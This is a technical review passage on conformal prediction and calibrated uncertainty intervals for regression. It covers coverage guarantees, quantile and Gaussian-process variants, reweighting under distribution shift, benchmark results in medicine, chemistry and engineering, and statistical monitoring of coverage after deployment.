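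REEF-GP's results with little data show the danger of learning from training residuals. Cutting the number of training wings from 500 to 50 raised the error from 1.24% to 9.68%. If the stated uncertainty had grown in proportion, the NLPD would have risen by about ln(9.68/1.24), or 2.1, to roughly −1.5. It instead rose to 0.34 on average and varied widely between the five runs, so the intervals were probably much too narrow in at least some of them.

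## Intervals with guaranteed average coverage from held-out residuals

Residual GPs, ensembles and dropout can all give intervals that are much too narrow, and users can detect this only by comparing the intervals with errors on held-out data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses those errors to set the width of the intervals. It guarantees their average coverage without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the network is accurate.

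### The steps of split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts from a finished network and n held-out cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe it in four steps:

1. Compute the absolute residual |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| for each held-out case.
2. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
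3. For coverage of 1 − α, take the value at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For a new case with prediction ŷ, return the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose a hospital has 19 held-out patients and wants 90% intervals, so α is 0.1 and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest absolute residuals are 6.5, 7.4 and 9.8 mg/L, the 18th smallest is 7.4. A patient with a predicted trough of 12.5 mg/L then gets an interval from 5.1 to 19.9 mg/L.

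Higher coverage requires more held-out cases. With 98 held-out patients, a 99% interval requires the residual at rank ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, but there are only 98 residuals, so the method returns an infinite interval. With 99 patients the rank is still 99, and q is the largest residual. In general, a finite interval requires at least 1/α − 1 held-out cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

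### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The proof assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one population, but usually fails when the held-out patients and the new patient come from different hospitals.

The network is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out cases, so if the cases are exchangeable, their residuals are too. In the example there are 20 absolute residuals, 19 known and the new patient's. If no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when this rank is 18 or lower, so the probability of coverage is 18/20, or 90%.

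For any n, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short general version of this proof.

This is also why the formula uses n + 1. With 10 held-out cases, 90% of the residuals are no larger than the ninth smallest, but using that residual as the half-width would give a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The formula instead selects the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

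The proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. An inaccurate network has large held-out residuals, so its intervals are wide. The proof requires held-out residuals because training residuals tend to be too small.

### Coverage for one held-out set

The guaranteed 90% is an average over new patients and over all the held-out sets that the hospital might have drawn. The hospital has only one such set, and the coverage it gives may be higher or lower. If there are no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 90% intervals, this gives:

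| Held-out cases | Rank used | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | below 0.01% |

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider 1,000 held-out cases enough for most purposes. About 96% of held-out sets this size give coverage between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). A hospital that wants to be about 95% sure that its coverage is at least 90% can use the 916th residual instead of the 901st, which makes the intervals slightly wider.

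Measuring the coverage adds further variation, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. If the hospital checks its intervals on 200 new patients, the standard deviation of the measured coverage rises from 0.9 to about 2.3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 87% would be no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Letting the width vary

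With plain absolute residuals, every patient gets an interval of the same width. In the earlier ward example, with standard deviations of 2 mg/L for stable patients and 6 mg/L for unstable ones, a large held-out set would give everyone ±7.7 mg/L.

To vary the width, one can divide each residual by an estimate of its likely size:

score = |y − ŷ| / u(x).

Here u(x) can be any positive number computed from the input, such as the standard deviation from a residual GP, the output of an error predictor or the disagreement within an ensemble. The remaining steps are the same, except that q is now a multiplier and the interval is ŷ ± q × u(x). The proof still holds if u was not fitted to the cases that determine q.

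The table shows what happens on the ward with three different estimates u, if the held-out set is large:

| u for stable patients | u for unstable patients | q | Interval, stable | Interval, unstable | Coverage, stable | Coverage, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 | ±3.3 | ±9.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.7 | ±7.7 | ±7.7 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 7.7 | ±23.1 | ±7.7 | 100% | 80% |

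In the first row, the estimates are only half the true standard deviations, but the multiplier makes up for this. In the last row, the estimates rank the patients in reverse order. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the intervals are far too wide for stable patients and too narrow for unstable ones. Angelopoulos and Bates make the general point that the guarantee holds for any score, but that one which ranks cases badly gives useless intervals.

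Conformal prediction can therefore correct the scale of a residual GP's intervals. If the GP assigns every patient a standard deviation of 2 mg/L but the errors on new patients have a standard deviation of 5 mg/L, the multiplier for 95% intervals will be about 4.9 instead of the usual 1.96. But every interval gets the same multiplier, so their relative widths do not change. On the protein data in the RIO tests, most intervals would still be nearly equal in width.

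### Starting from estimated quantiles

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a model that predicts two quantiles instead of the mean. For a 90% interval, these are the values that the outcome should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. A network can learn them with the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction 1 mg/L too low and 0.05 for one 1 mg/L too high. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction.

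These estimates have no coverage guarantee, so the method adjusts them with held-out cases. If the estimated quantiles are lo(x) and hi(x), the score is

score = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)).

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the estimated interval and negative if it lies inside. For an interval from 8 to 17 mg/L, an outcome of 18.5 scores 1.5 and an outcome of 15 scores −2. The method then takes the score at the usual rank, k, subtracts it from the lower end of each new interval and adds it to the upper end. If a new interval also ran from 8 to 17 mg/L, a rank-k score of 1.2 would widen it to 6.8–18.2, while a score of −0.8 would narrow it to 8.8–16.2.

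Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets with 20 random splits each, aiming for 90% coverage. They rescaled the outcomes so that they could average interval widths across data sets.

| Method, using neural networks | Average width | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residuals | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Residuals divided by estimated error size | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
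| Estimated quantiles without adjustment | 1.49 | 88.5% |

All three conformal methods had the right coverage. The one that starts from quantiles gave by far the narrowest intervals and did better than the other two on 10 of the 11 data sets. Sesia and Candès (2019) found in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that it also typically gives narrower intervals than another quantile-based method.

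The comparison put the second method at an unnecessary disadvantage because its error predictor learned from training residuals. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that these residuals are too small and make the interval widths adapt less well, but argue that using them is necessary for valid coverage. However, computing the residuals on a third part of the data, or by cross-fitting within the training data, would also preserve the guarantee. Their results therefore don't show how quantile regression compares with a well-trained error predictor.

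Dividing by an estimated error size can also make the intervals wider if all errors have the same typical size, because the estimate then only adds noise. Romano and colleagues credit this observation to *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016).

For dosing, it may matter whether outcomes outside the interval fall above or below it. Intervals with 90% coverage could have all their misses on the toxic side. Romano and colleagues give a version that adjusts the two ends separately, so that on average at most 5% of outcomes fall above the interval and at most 5% below it. In their tests, this raised the average width of the intervals for neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58.

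Quantile regression usually means training a new network. Someone who already has a trained network could instead fit the two quantiles to its residuals and add them to its predictions. They would fit the quantiles on one part of the held-out data and calculate the adjustment on another.

### Conformal prediction with Gaussian processes

A GP's own intervals are reliable only if its kernel and noise model suit the data. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) reviews theoretical results on this problem. One of them, by Hadji and Szabó (2021), shows that when the length scale is chosen by marginal likelihood, the coverage of a GP's uncertainty region can fall to zero for many functions as data accumulate.

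Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, combines GPs with full conformal prediction, which needs no separate held-out set. For each possible outcome of a new case, the method adds the case with that outcome to the data, predicts every case from all the others, and keeps the outcome if the new case's residual is not unusually large compared with the rest. A neural network would have to be retrained for every candidate outcome. In a GP with fixed hyperparameters, each residual is a linear function of the candidate, so an algorithm can find the interval's end points directly.

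Papadopoulos divides each residual by the GP's standard deviation for that case. He tested the method on four small data sets, with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation. The table gives results for house prices in 506 areas of Boston and for the performance of 209 computer processors. The last column shows the average interval width without this division.

| Data and stated coverage | Missed by GP | GP width | Missed by conformal GP | Conformal width | Conformal width, plain residuals |
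|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, 95% | 5.0% | 11.0 | 4.9% | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Houses, 99% | 2.7% | 14.5 | 0.9% | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Processors, 95% | 9.3% | 130 | 5.2% | 165 | 177 |
| Processors, 99% | 5.6% | 170 | 1.1% | 253 | 537 |

The plain GP's 95% intervals had the right coverage for the house prices, but its 99% intervals missed almost three times as many outcomes as they should have. On the processor data, both kinds of interval were too narrow. The conformal intervals had close to the stated coverage everywhere and were wider where the GP's intervals had been too narrow.

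The last two columns show that the GP's standard deviations cut the average width of the 99% intervals on the processor data by more than half, so they must have identified many of the cases with large errors. They did not improve the 95% intervals on the house prices.

The proof requires the method to treat the new case exactly like the others, but in his experiment Papadopoulos chose the GP's hyperparameters using only the training cases. The guarantee is therefore approximate, although the measured coverage shows no serious problem.

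Full conformal prediction is most attractive when data are scarce. On a data set of 167 servo mechanisms, a method that set aside a quarter of the training cases returned infinite 95% intervals because it had only about 38 cases for setting the width, and placing 2.5% of the probability in each tail requires at least 39. Papadopoulos's method used all the cases and gave finite intervals. One could apply his method to a residual GP by treating the finished network as fixed and using only held-out residuals, both to fit the GP and to set the widths.

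These methods give an interval at one chosen level, but a clinician may want the probability that a trough exceeds 20 mg/L. Pion and Vazquez construct whole predictive distributions, which give such probabilities, for GPs whose observations contain no noise, such as the results of a deterministic simulation. One of their methods uses conformal prediction, which guarantees average coverage, and gives a distribution that rises in steps. Another lacks this guarantee. It keeps the GP's mean and replaces the Gaussian with a smooth curve whose tails can be heavier or lighter. In an example with 150 observations of a standard test function, both methods improved the calibration without making the predictions less accurate.

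### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

A patient would like an interval that is right 90% of the time for people with exactly the same record, rather than across the whole ward. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, if a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly.

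This is because the data cannot rule out an abrupt change at the new patient's input. Suppose the patient has a creatinine clearance of 61.3 mL/min, and a narrow range around this value includes only one patient in a million. A data set of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody in that range. Now suppose two worlds are identical except that, inside the range, troughs are near 12 mg/L in one and near 1,000 mg/L in the other. The data almost always look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same interval. To have 90% coverage in the second world, the interval must include values near 1,000 about 90% of the time. The same argument applies to a million, or any other value, so the interval has to be infinitely long on average.

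A pharmacologist would dismiss the second world, so the result leaves room for useful methods that assume such worlds don't occur. If outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, for example, a method can approach the right coverage at each input as the amount of data grows. The result also does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a blood group. It rules out an assumption-free guarantee at every input, but a particular method may still have good coverage for most patients.

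Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple method is to give everyone a 99.5% interval. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%, of its patients. With Gaussian errors, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and they require at least 199 held-out cases. Barber and colleagues prove that if the inputs are continuous, no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution. For groups as small as 1% of patients, everyone would need a 99.95% interval.

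### Coverage within chosen groups

The difficulty comes from requiring coverage in every conceivable group. If a hospital names a few groups in advance, it can sort each group's held-out residuals separately and use that group's own q. The proof then applies within each group. In the earlier example, where the intervals covered only 50% of the rare cases, this would give both groups at least 90% coverage on average.

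Each group needs enough held-out cases of its own. With 15 held-out patients in a rare group, the 90% interval uses the largest of the 15 residuals, so one unusual patient can determine the interval's width for the whole group. The groups must also depend only on what is known before the outcome.

A patient may belong to more than one group, such as the severely obese and those with unstable kidneys. Barber and colleagues compute a half-width for each group, with a slightly higher rank than usual, and give the patient the largest one that applies. If the half-width is 9 mg/L for obesity and 12 mg/L for unstable kidneys, the patient gets ±12 mg/L. This guarantees coverage in every listed group that is large enough, but the intervals widen as the list grows. If the listed groups can separate the available cases in every possible way, the method again does no better than giving everyone a much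 wider interval.

Researchers have continued to look for guarantees between these extremes. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes several, including a method by Zhang and Candès (2024) that comes close to coverage for individual inputs if the scores follow a mixture distribution. The basic method does not require this assumption.

### Reweighting when the population changes

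Exchangeability fails if a hospital uses the intervals on a different population. Tibshirani and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but patients with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes as before.

Suppose the held-out patients are half stable and half unstable, but 80% of patients at a new hospital are unstable. The old interval of ±7.7 mg/L would cover only about 84% of outcomes there. To correct this, we give each held-out residual a weight w(x), which is the share of that type of patient at the new hospital divided by their share in the held-out data. The weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for stable patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for unstable ones. With these weights, the 90% half-width rises to about 9.2 mg/L, which restores the average coverage.

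The new patient also gets a weight. Its residual is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, and the half-width is the smallest held-out residual q for which

(total weight of held-out residuals up to q) / (total weight of all held-out residuals + w(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new patient's weight exceeds a fraction α of the denominator, no held-out residual is large enough, so the interval is infinite. This happens when such patients are much more common at the new hospital than in the held-out data. A residual GP's interval cannot exceed a fixed width, however unusual the patient is.

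Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on the 1,503 noise measurements in the airfoil data. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, used another quarter to set the interval widths for 90% coverage, and drew two test sets from the rest. One test set had the original mix of inputs, and the other favoured certain frequencies and flow conditions.

| Test set | Weights | Average coverage |
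|---|---|---|
| Original mix | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted mix | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted mix | True | 90.8% |
| Shifted mix | Estimated | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the inputs of the two populations apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input comes from the new population, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires inputs from the new population but no outcomes. However, the exact guarantee no longer applies, because the estimated weights may be wrong. The test was also easy in some respects, because it used only five inputs and one of the classifiers, logistic regression, exactly matched the form of the shift the researchers had created. A random forest gave the same average coverage but sometimes much longer intervals.

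Weighting also makes the coverage vary more from one held-out set to the next, because some cases count for little. The effective number of cases is commonly approximated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. In the hospital example, this formula gives an effective number of about 735 for 1,000 held-out patients. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), which extends the weighting to whole predictive distributions, notes the same increase in variability.

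The guarantee depends on assumptions that a hospital may not know to be true. The weights must be correct up to a constant factor, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) also assumes when analysing coverage for a single data set. Every kind of patient at the new hospital must also be possible in the old population. If the old data excluded patients on renal replacement therapy, for example, no weight can make up for their absence.

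The standard method also assumes that the new population does not depend on the data already collected, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. This assumption fails when a model uses earlier results to choose which cases to test next, and the method then requires more complex weights.

The relation between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same. If the new hospital takes its blood samples at a different time after the dose, and the record doesn't include the time, patients with identical records will have different troughs there. The hospital can't detect this from inputs alone, so it needs some measured outcomes. Once it has enough, it can compute q directly from its own patients' residuals, without weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes similar weights for label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes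 rather than the mix of inputs, but these need their own assumption.

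## Calibration on changed data and rare cases in high-stakes fields

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Reweighting corrects conformal intervals for only one kind of shift, in which a hospital sees familiar types of patients in new but known proportions. Estimates can also fail without a shift, if coverage is good on average but one group has poor coverage or a few errors are enormous.

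### Four ways a calibrated estimate can fail

The inputs may change. For example, a hospital might open a burns unit where some patients clear vancomycin faster than anyone in the training data. A residual GP gives these patients wider intervals, but only up to its variance ceiling. An ensemble's intervals widen if its members happen to extrapolate differently.

The relation between input and outcome may change instead. For example, a ward may start taking blood at a different time after the dose, and the record may not include the time. If this raises measured levels by 4 mg/L for patients with the same records, and the errors previously had a standard deviation of 4 mg/L, a 95% interval will cover only 83% of outcomes.

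A small group may have poor coverage from the start, hidden by a good average, like the rare cases in the earlier example.

Finally, the uncertainty estimates may be least accurate for rare, large errors. Suppose a network's errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, and a residual GP has estimated their standard deviation correctly. Its 95% intervals cover 95.7% of outcomes, so an ordinary coverage check would not reveal a problem. However, errors larger than four standard deviations occur about once in 160 cases, rather than the once in 16,000 expected under a Gaussian.

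| Problem | Residual GP | Ensemble | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Wider, up to a limit; less so if the network's prediction is an ordinary one | Wider if the members disagree | Same width with plain residuals; possibly infinite with reweighting |
| Changed relation | No change | No change | No change until someone adds new outcomes |
| Small group | Almost the same width as for everyone else | Wider if the members disagree or have learned a larger variance | Right on average, possibly wrong for the group |
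| Heavy tails | Far too low a probability for very large errors | Usually the same, if it assumes a Gaussian | Right coverage, but no information on how far the misses fall outside |

A conformal interval can include more extreme outcomes if the user sets a higher coverage level, but a finite 99.9% interval needs at least 999 held-out cases.

### Why a changed relation is invisible without outcomes

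A method that uses only the inputs and the network's output cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs are still familiar. Suppose two hospitals have the same distribution of patient records, but identical records lead to different troughs at each hospital. The network computes its predictions from the records, so the predictions also have the same distribution at both. The same is true of anything else computed from the records and predictions, including a GP's variance, the disagreement within an ensemble and the distance to the nearest training case.

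An alarm based on these quantities that goes off for 5% of patient batches at the first hospital will therefore go off for 5% at the second, even if every prediction interval there misses the true value. A better network or more computing power cannot change this. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the inputs often change too, which can prompt someone to investigate, but the inputs alone don't show how large the resulting errors are.

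*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* gives a possible example of such a change. The model estimates the risk of a long hospital stay after repair of the aorta. It was almost perfectly calibrated on patients from the original hospital. At a second hospital, the actual odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 36%. The ranking of patients by risk was much less affected. The study suggests differences in care and discharge practices as a cause, although the patients also differed somewhat in age.

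### What benchmarks of distribution shift have found

Early large-scale tests dealt with classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data. For two of the image sets, they distorted the test images in 16 ways at five levels of intensity. Every method's calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary test images but not on strongly distorted ones. On shifted advertising data, it did worse than no adjustment.

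Ensembles performed best on changed data in most tasks, and five members gave most of the benefit. Two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network on distorted images, and a Gaussian process in the last layer did no better than those two methods.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested prediction intervals for regression from images. They first adjusted every method's intervals on validation data to cover 90% of outcomes. Coverage stayed close to 90% on two synthetic data sets without a shift. When the task was to measure the area of cell nuclei in tissue images from another institution, most methods covered 55–70% of outcomes. When methods trained on Austrian patients measured the area of skin lesions in Australian patients, the best one covered about 82%. Ensembles and conformal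 prediction both fell short of 90%. Withholding predictions for images with unfamiliar features helped, but the remaining intervals were often still too narrow.

The more recent *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods, including GPs, on seven data sets, with 95% intervals. In the mild shift, the test cases favoured one end of some variable but overlapped with the training data. In the hard shift, they came from a new range or regime, such as concrete more than 28 days old after training on younger concrete. The table gives averages over the data sets. The last column is the average interval width as a share of the full range of outcomes.

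| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Worst group, mild shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Conformal, plain residuals | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, residuals scaled by a GP | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
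| Conformal, reweighted quantiles | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% (of cases answered) | 36% |

The GP methods kept more of their coverage under the hard shift, but mainly because their intervals were very wide. On data from a simulated ship's engine, a GP with the radial basis function kernel covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of outcomes. When the researchers used the training data to select the kernel, coverage fell to 80%. On the heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Validation on data within the training range could not show which kernel would do better outside it.

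The averages also combine very different results. The GP-scaled conformal intervals covered every outcome in the concrete data but only 32% in the yacht data.

The ensemble's intervals were too narrow under the hard shift, but they tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. An engineer could have used them to choose which predictions to check. Rescaling might restore their coverage, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a scaling factor estimated before the shift would still work afterwards.

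The reweighted method seems to do best, but under the hard shift it returned infinite intervals for 85% of cases on average. An infinite interval is reasonable for a case unlike any in the held-out data, as long as someone has a plan for such cases. The finite intervals were not always reliable. On the concrete data, only 3% of cases got finite intervals, and these covered 67% of outcomes. Under the mild shift, the method returned infinite intervals for 26% of cases with estimated weights and 28% with the exact weights, so poor weight estimates were not the cause. The intervals were infinite because so few held-out cases had most of the weight.

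The benchmark did not include a residual GP. Its intervals would probably have been narrower than the plain GP's, because a residual GP's variance ceiling reflects the network's residuals rather than the spread of the outcomes. Without a shift, typical errors in the benchmark were about 5% of the outcome range, and a residual GP with a ceiling at that level could not give a 95% interval wider than about ±10% of the range. Under the hard shift, however, the average RMSE was 18–39% of the range, depending on the method. A residual GP could still do well if its network extrapolated correctly, since its intervals would at least be centred in the right place.

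### Coverage in medicine

Many clinical studies of conformal prediction predict categories, so the method returns a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Coverage is then the share of patients whose set includes the right answer. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* tested such sets for predicting death from sepsis. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* graded eye disease, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* sorted skin lesions, and *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) predicted chronic kidney disease. All four aimed for 90% coverage.

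| Task | New data | Coverage, familiar data | Coverage, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from sepsis | Records from many other hospitals | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Skin lesions | Photographs from other devices | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | Another image collection | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Kidney disease | Hospital records, after a public data set | 97% | 22–25% |

The sepsis model nearly kept its stated coverage on about 10,000 outside patients, which shows that calibration can survive a change of hospital. It did so partly by returning an ambiguous answer, both "survives" and "dies", for 39% of patients, up from 29%.

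The kidney models did the opposite. One returned a single answer for every hospital patient and was wrong for about three quarters of them. A clinician who took a single answer as a sign of confidence would have been misled about most of these patients.

The eye-disease figures are for one network and the simplest of four conformal methods. With the same network, the other three had coverage between 67% and 77% on the new images, so none of them solved the problem.

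The closest comparison for numerical predictions is the tissue-image test of Gustafsson and colleagues. *Degrees of uncertainty* reported better results for predicting core body temperature from measurements outside the body. Its nominal 90% conformal intervals covered 94.8% of test outcomes, while the intervals from an older method, ECTemp, covered 14.8%. This shows that a method can be very overconfident without conformal adjustment, but the test was not done at another hospital.

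Pooling the results of several hospitals can hide poor coverage at one of them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses this effect and finds that improvements for selected patient groups did not carry over uniformly to individual hospitals. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* warns that models moved between hospitals may be poorly calibrated for some subgroups, even when their overall performance is comparable.

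Errors at the high-risk end are worth checking separately. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* compared stated and actual 30-day mortality in intensive-care patients from four sources. In all four, the gap was largest for the tenth of patients with the highest stated risk. The model understated their risk in two sources and overstated it in the other two, so no single correction would have worked for all four.

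### Molecules

Drug researchers often need predictions for compounds unlike those already tested. They simulate this by splitting the data by scaffold, the core ring structure of a molecule, so that no test molecule shares a scaffold with the training data. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) did this in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* to predict lipophilicity, or how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. They trained boosted decision trees on about 2,500 molecules and tested 90% conformal intervals on 832 others, repeating the experiment 18 times.

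With the same model and test molecules, switching the held-out data from molecules with familiar scaffolds to molecules with new ones raised the intervals' coverage from 84.1% to 90.4% of outcomes and made the intervals about 15% wider. A drug company can do this only after it has measured a few hundred molecules with the new scaffolds.

Interval width was a poor guide to how novel a molecule was. It correlated more strongly with how much lipophilicity varied among similar training molecules (rank correlation 0.31) than with how different the new molecule was from them (0.18). The errors, however, were more closely related to novelty. A chemist who discarded the molecules with the widest intervals would therefore have removed many from well-studied but variable families and kept some unfamiliar ones.

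Coverage held up better in two other studies. *Trust Beyond Accuracy* predicted the temperature at which polymers turn from glassy to rubbery. Its 95% intervals covered 94–96% of outcomes in every test, including those with unfamiliar groups of polymers, although its point predictions for those groups were less accurate. *Beyond Heuristics* used a second model to help set interval widths for a collection of chemical models. Its 90% intervals covered 88.8% of outcomes for the predictions that scored as least reliable on an established index. However, the evaluation combined test molecules with the original models' training molecules, which probably made coverage look better than it would be for new molecules.

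Error predictors were already in use in this field in 2015. *Improved large-scale prediction of growth inhibition patterns* predicted how strongly compounds slow the growth of cancer cells, and used a second model that predicted the error to scale its conformal intervals. Its random split put the same compounds and cell lines in both the training and test data, so it did not test coverage on new kinds of compounds or cell lines.

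Rare outcomes can have poor coverage even without new scaffolds. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) classified molecules by whether they can enter the brain from the blood. Coverage of the less common class was 64.8% with random splits and 61.3% with new scaffolds. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the 61.3% to 94.1%. The method can test each possible class against its own threshold, so a molecule's class need not be known in advance, whereas a regression interval that varies by group requires the group to be known.

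### Engines, sensors and steel

Lawal and colleagues included an aviation test that used data from a NASA jet engine simulator to predict how many more cycles an engine could run before failure. The training engines had one type of fault. Conformal intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% covered 96% of outcomes for new engines with only that type of fault and 94% for engines that could also develop a second type.

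Splitting the data incorrectly lowered coverage more than the new fault did. When the researchers drew the held-out cases from the same engines as the training cases, coverage fell to 90% on new engines without any new fault, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. Records from an engine already in the training data are easier to predict, so their residuals are too small. For the same reason, all measurements from one hospital patient should be in either the training data or the held-out data.

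The researchers' only field deployment over time was a low-cost carbon monoxide sensor beside an Italian road. They trained models on readings from before December and tested them on the following months. Almost all winter readings were within the earlier range on each input, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor changed how its signals related to the true concentration. A GP's nominal 95% intervals covered at least 93% of held-out readings from the earlier period, but only 69–74% of readings in each month from December to March. The ensemble covered 77–84% and conformalized quantile regression 86–93%. Nobody could have predicted the drop from the autumn results, because it came with the change of season.

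*SteelAgent* (2026) reports that nominal 90% intervals for the strength of steel had coverage between 37.6% and 91.0%, depending on which part of the data was held out. Coverage was lowest when an entire data source was held out. The average interval width ranged only from 357 to 412 megapascals across the tests, so it was little indication of the large drop in coverage.

None of these field studies fitted a GP to a network's residuals. But the conformal intervals depend on residuals, and their results suggest that even residuals from held-out cases are of limited use when those cases differ from the new ones.

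### Monitoring coverage after deployment

The only direct way to detect a fall in coverage is to compare intervals with measured outcomes. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall from 95% to 90%, which doubles the share of misses from 5% to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of outcomes is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 150.

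The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the Gaussian quantiles for the two chosen probabilities. Since misses come in whole numbers, the exact calculation gives a slightly larger figure. If the hospital raises an alarm at 14 or more misses in 170 outcomes, it has a 4.7% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detection.

Larger falls are much easier to detect. Fourteen outcomes are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 70%, as in the sensor test, if the alarm is set at three misses. Small groups are harder to monitor. If a group makes up 5% of patients, collecting 170 outcomes from it takes about 3,400 patients. These figures also assume that outcomes are independent, and ten measurements from one patient provide less information than one measurement from each of ten patients.

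A hospital that repeats the test after every new patient will, over time, have far more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. *SteelAgent* suggests watching a rolling estimate of coverage but does not establish how often it would give a false alarm. One solution is to keep a running score that starts at 1, doubles with each outcome outside its interval and is multiplied by 0.947 (0.90/0.95) with each outcome inside. If coverage is 95%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. If coverage is 90% from the start, the score takes roughly 160 outcomes on average to reach 20. After a long period of good coverage, the score will be close to zero, so a later fall in coverage takes longer to detect. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1 avoids this delay, but the 5% limit no longer holds.

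After an alarm, the hospital can recompute its intervals from recent local outcomes. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection, and its 90% prediction sets contained the correct cell type for 90.2% of another 1,000. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis in four patient groups, and recalibrating on outcomes from the new group restored coverage to near its target.

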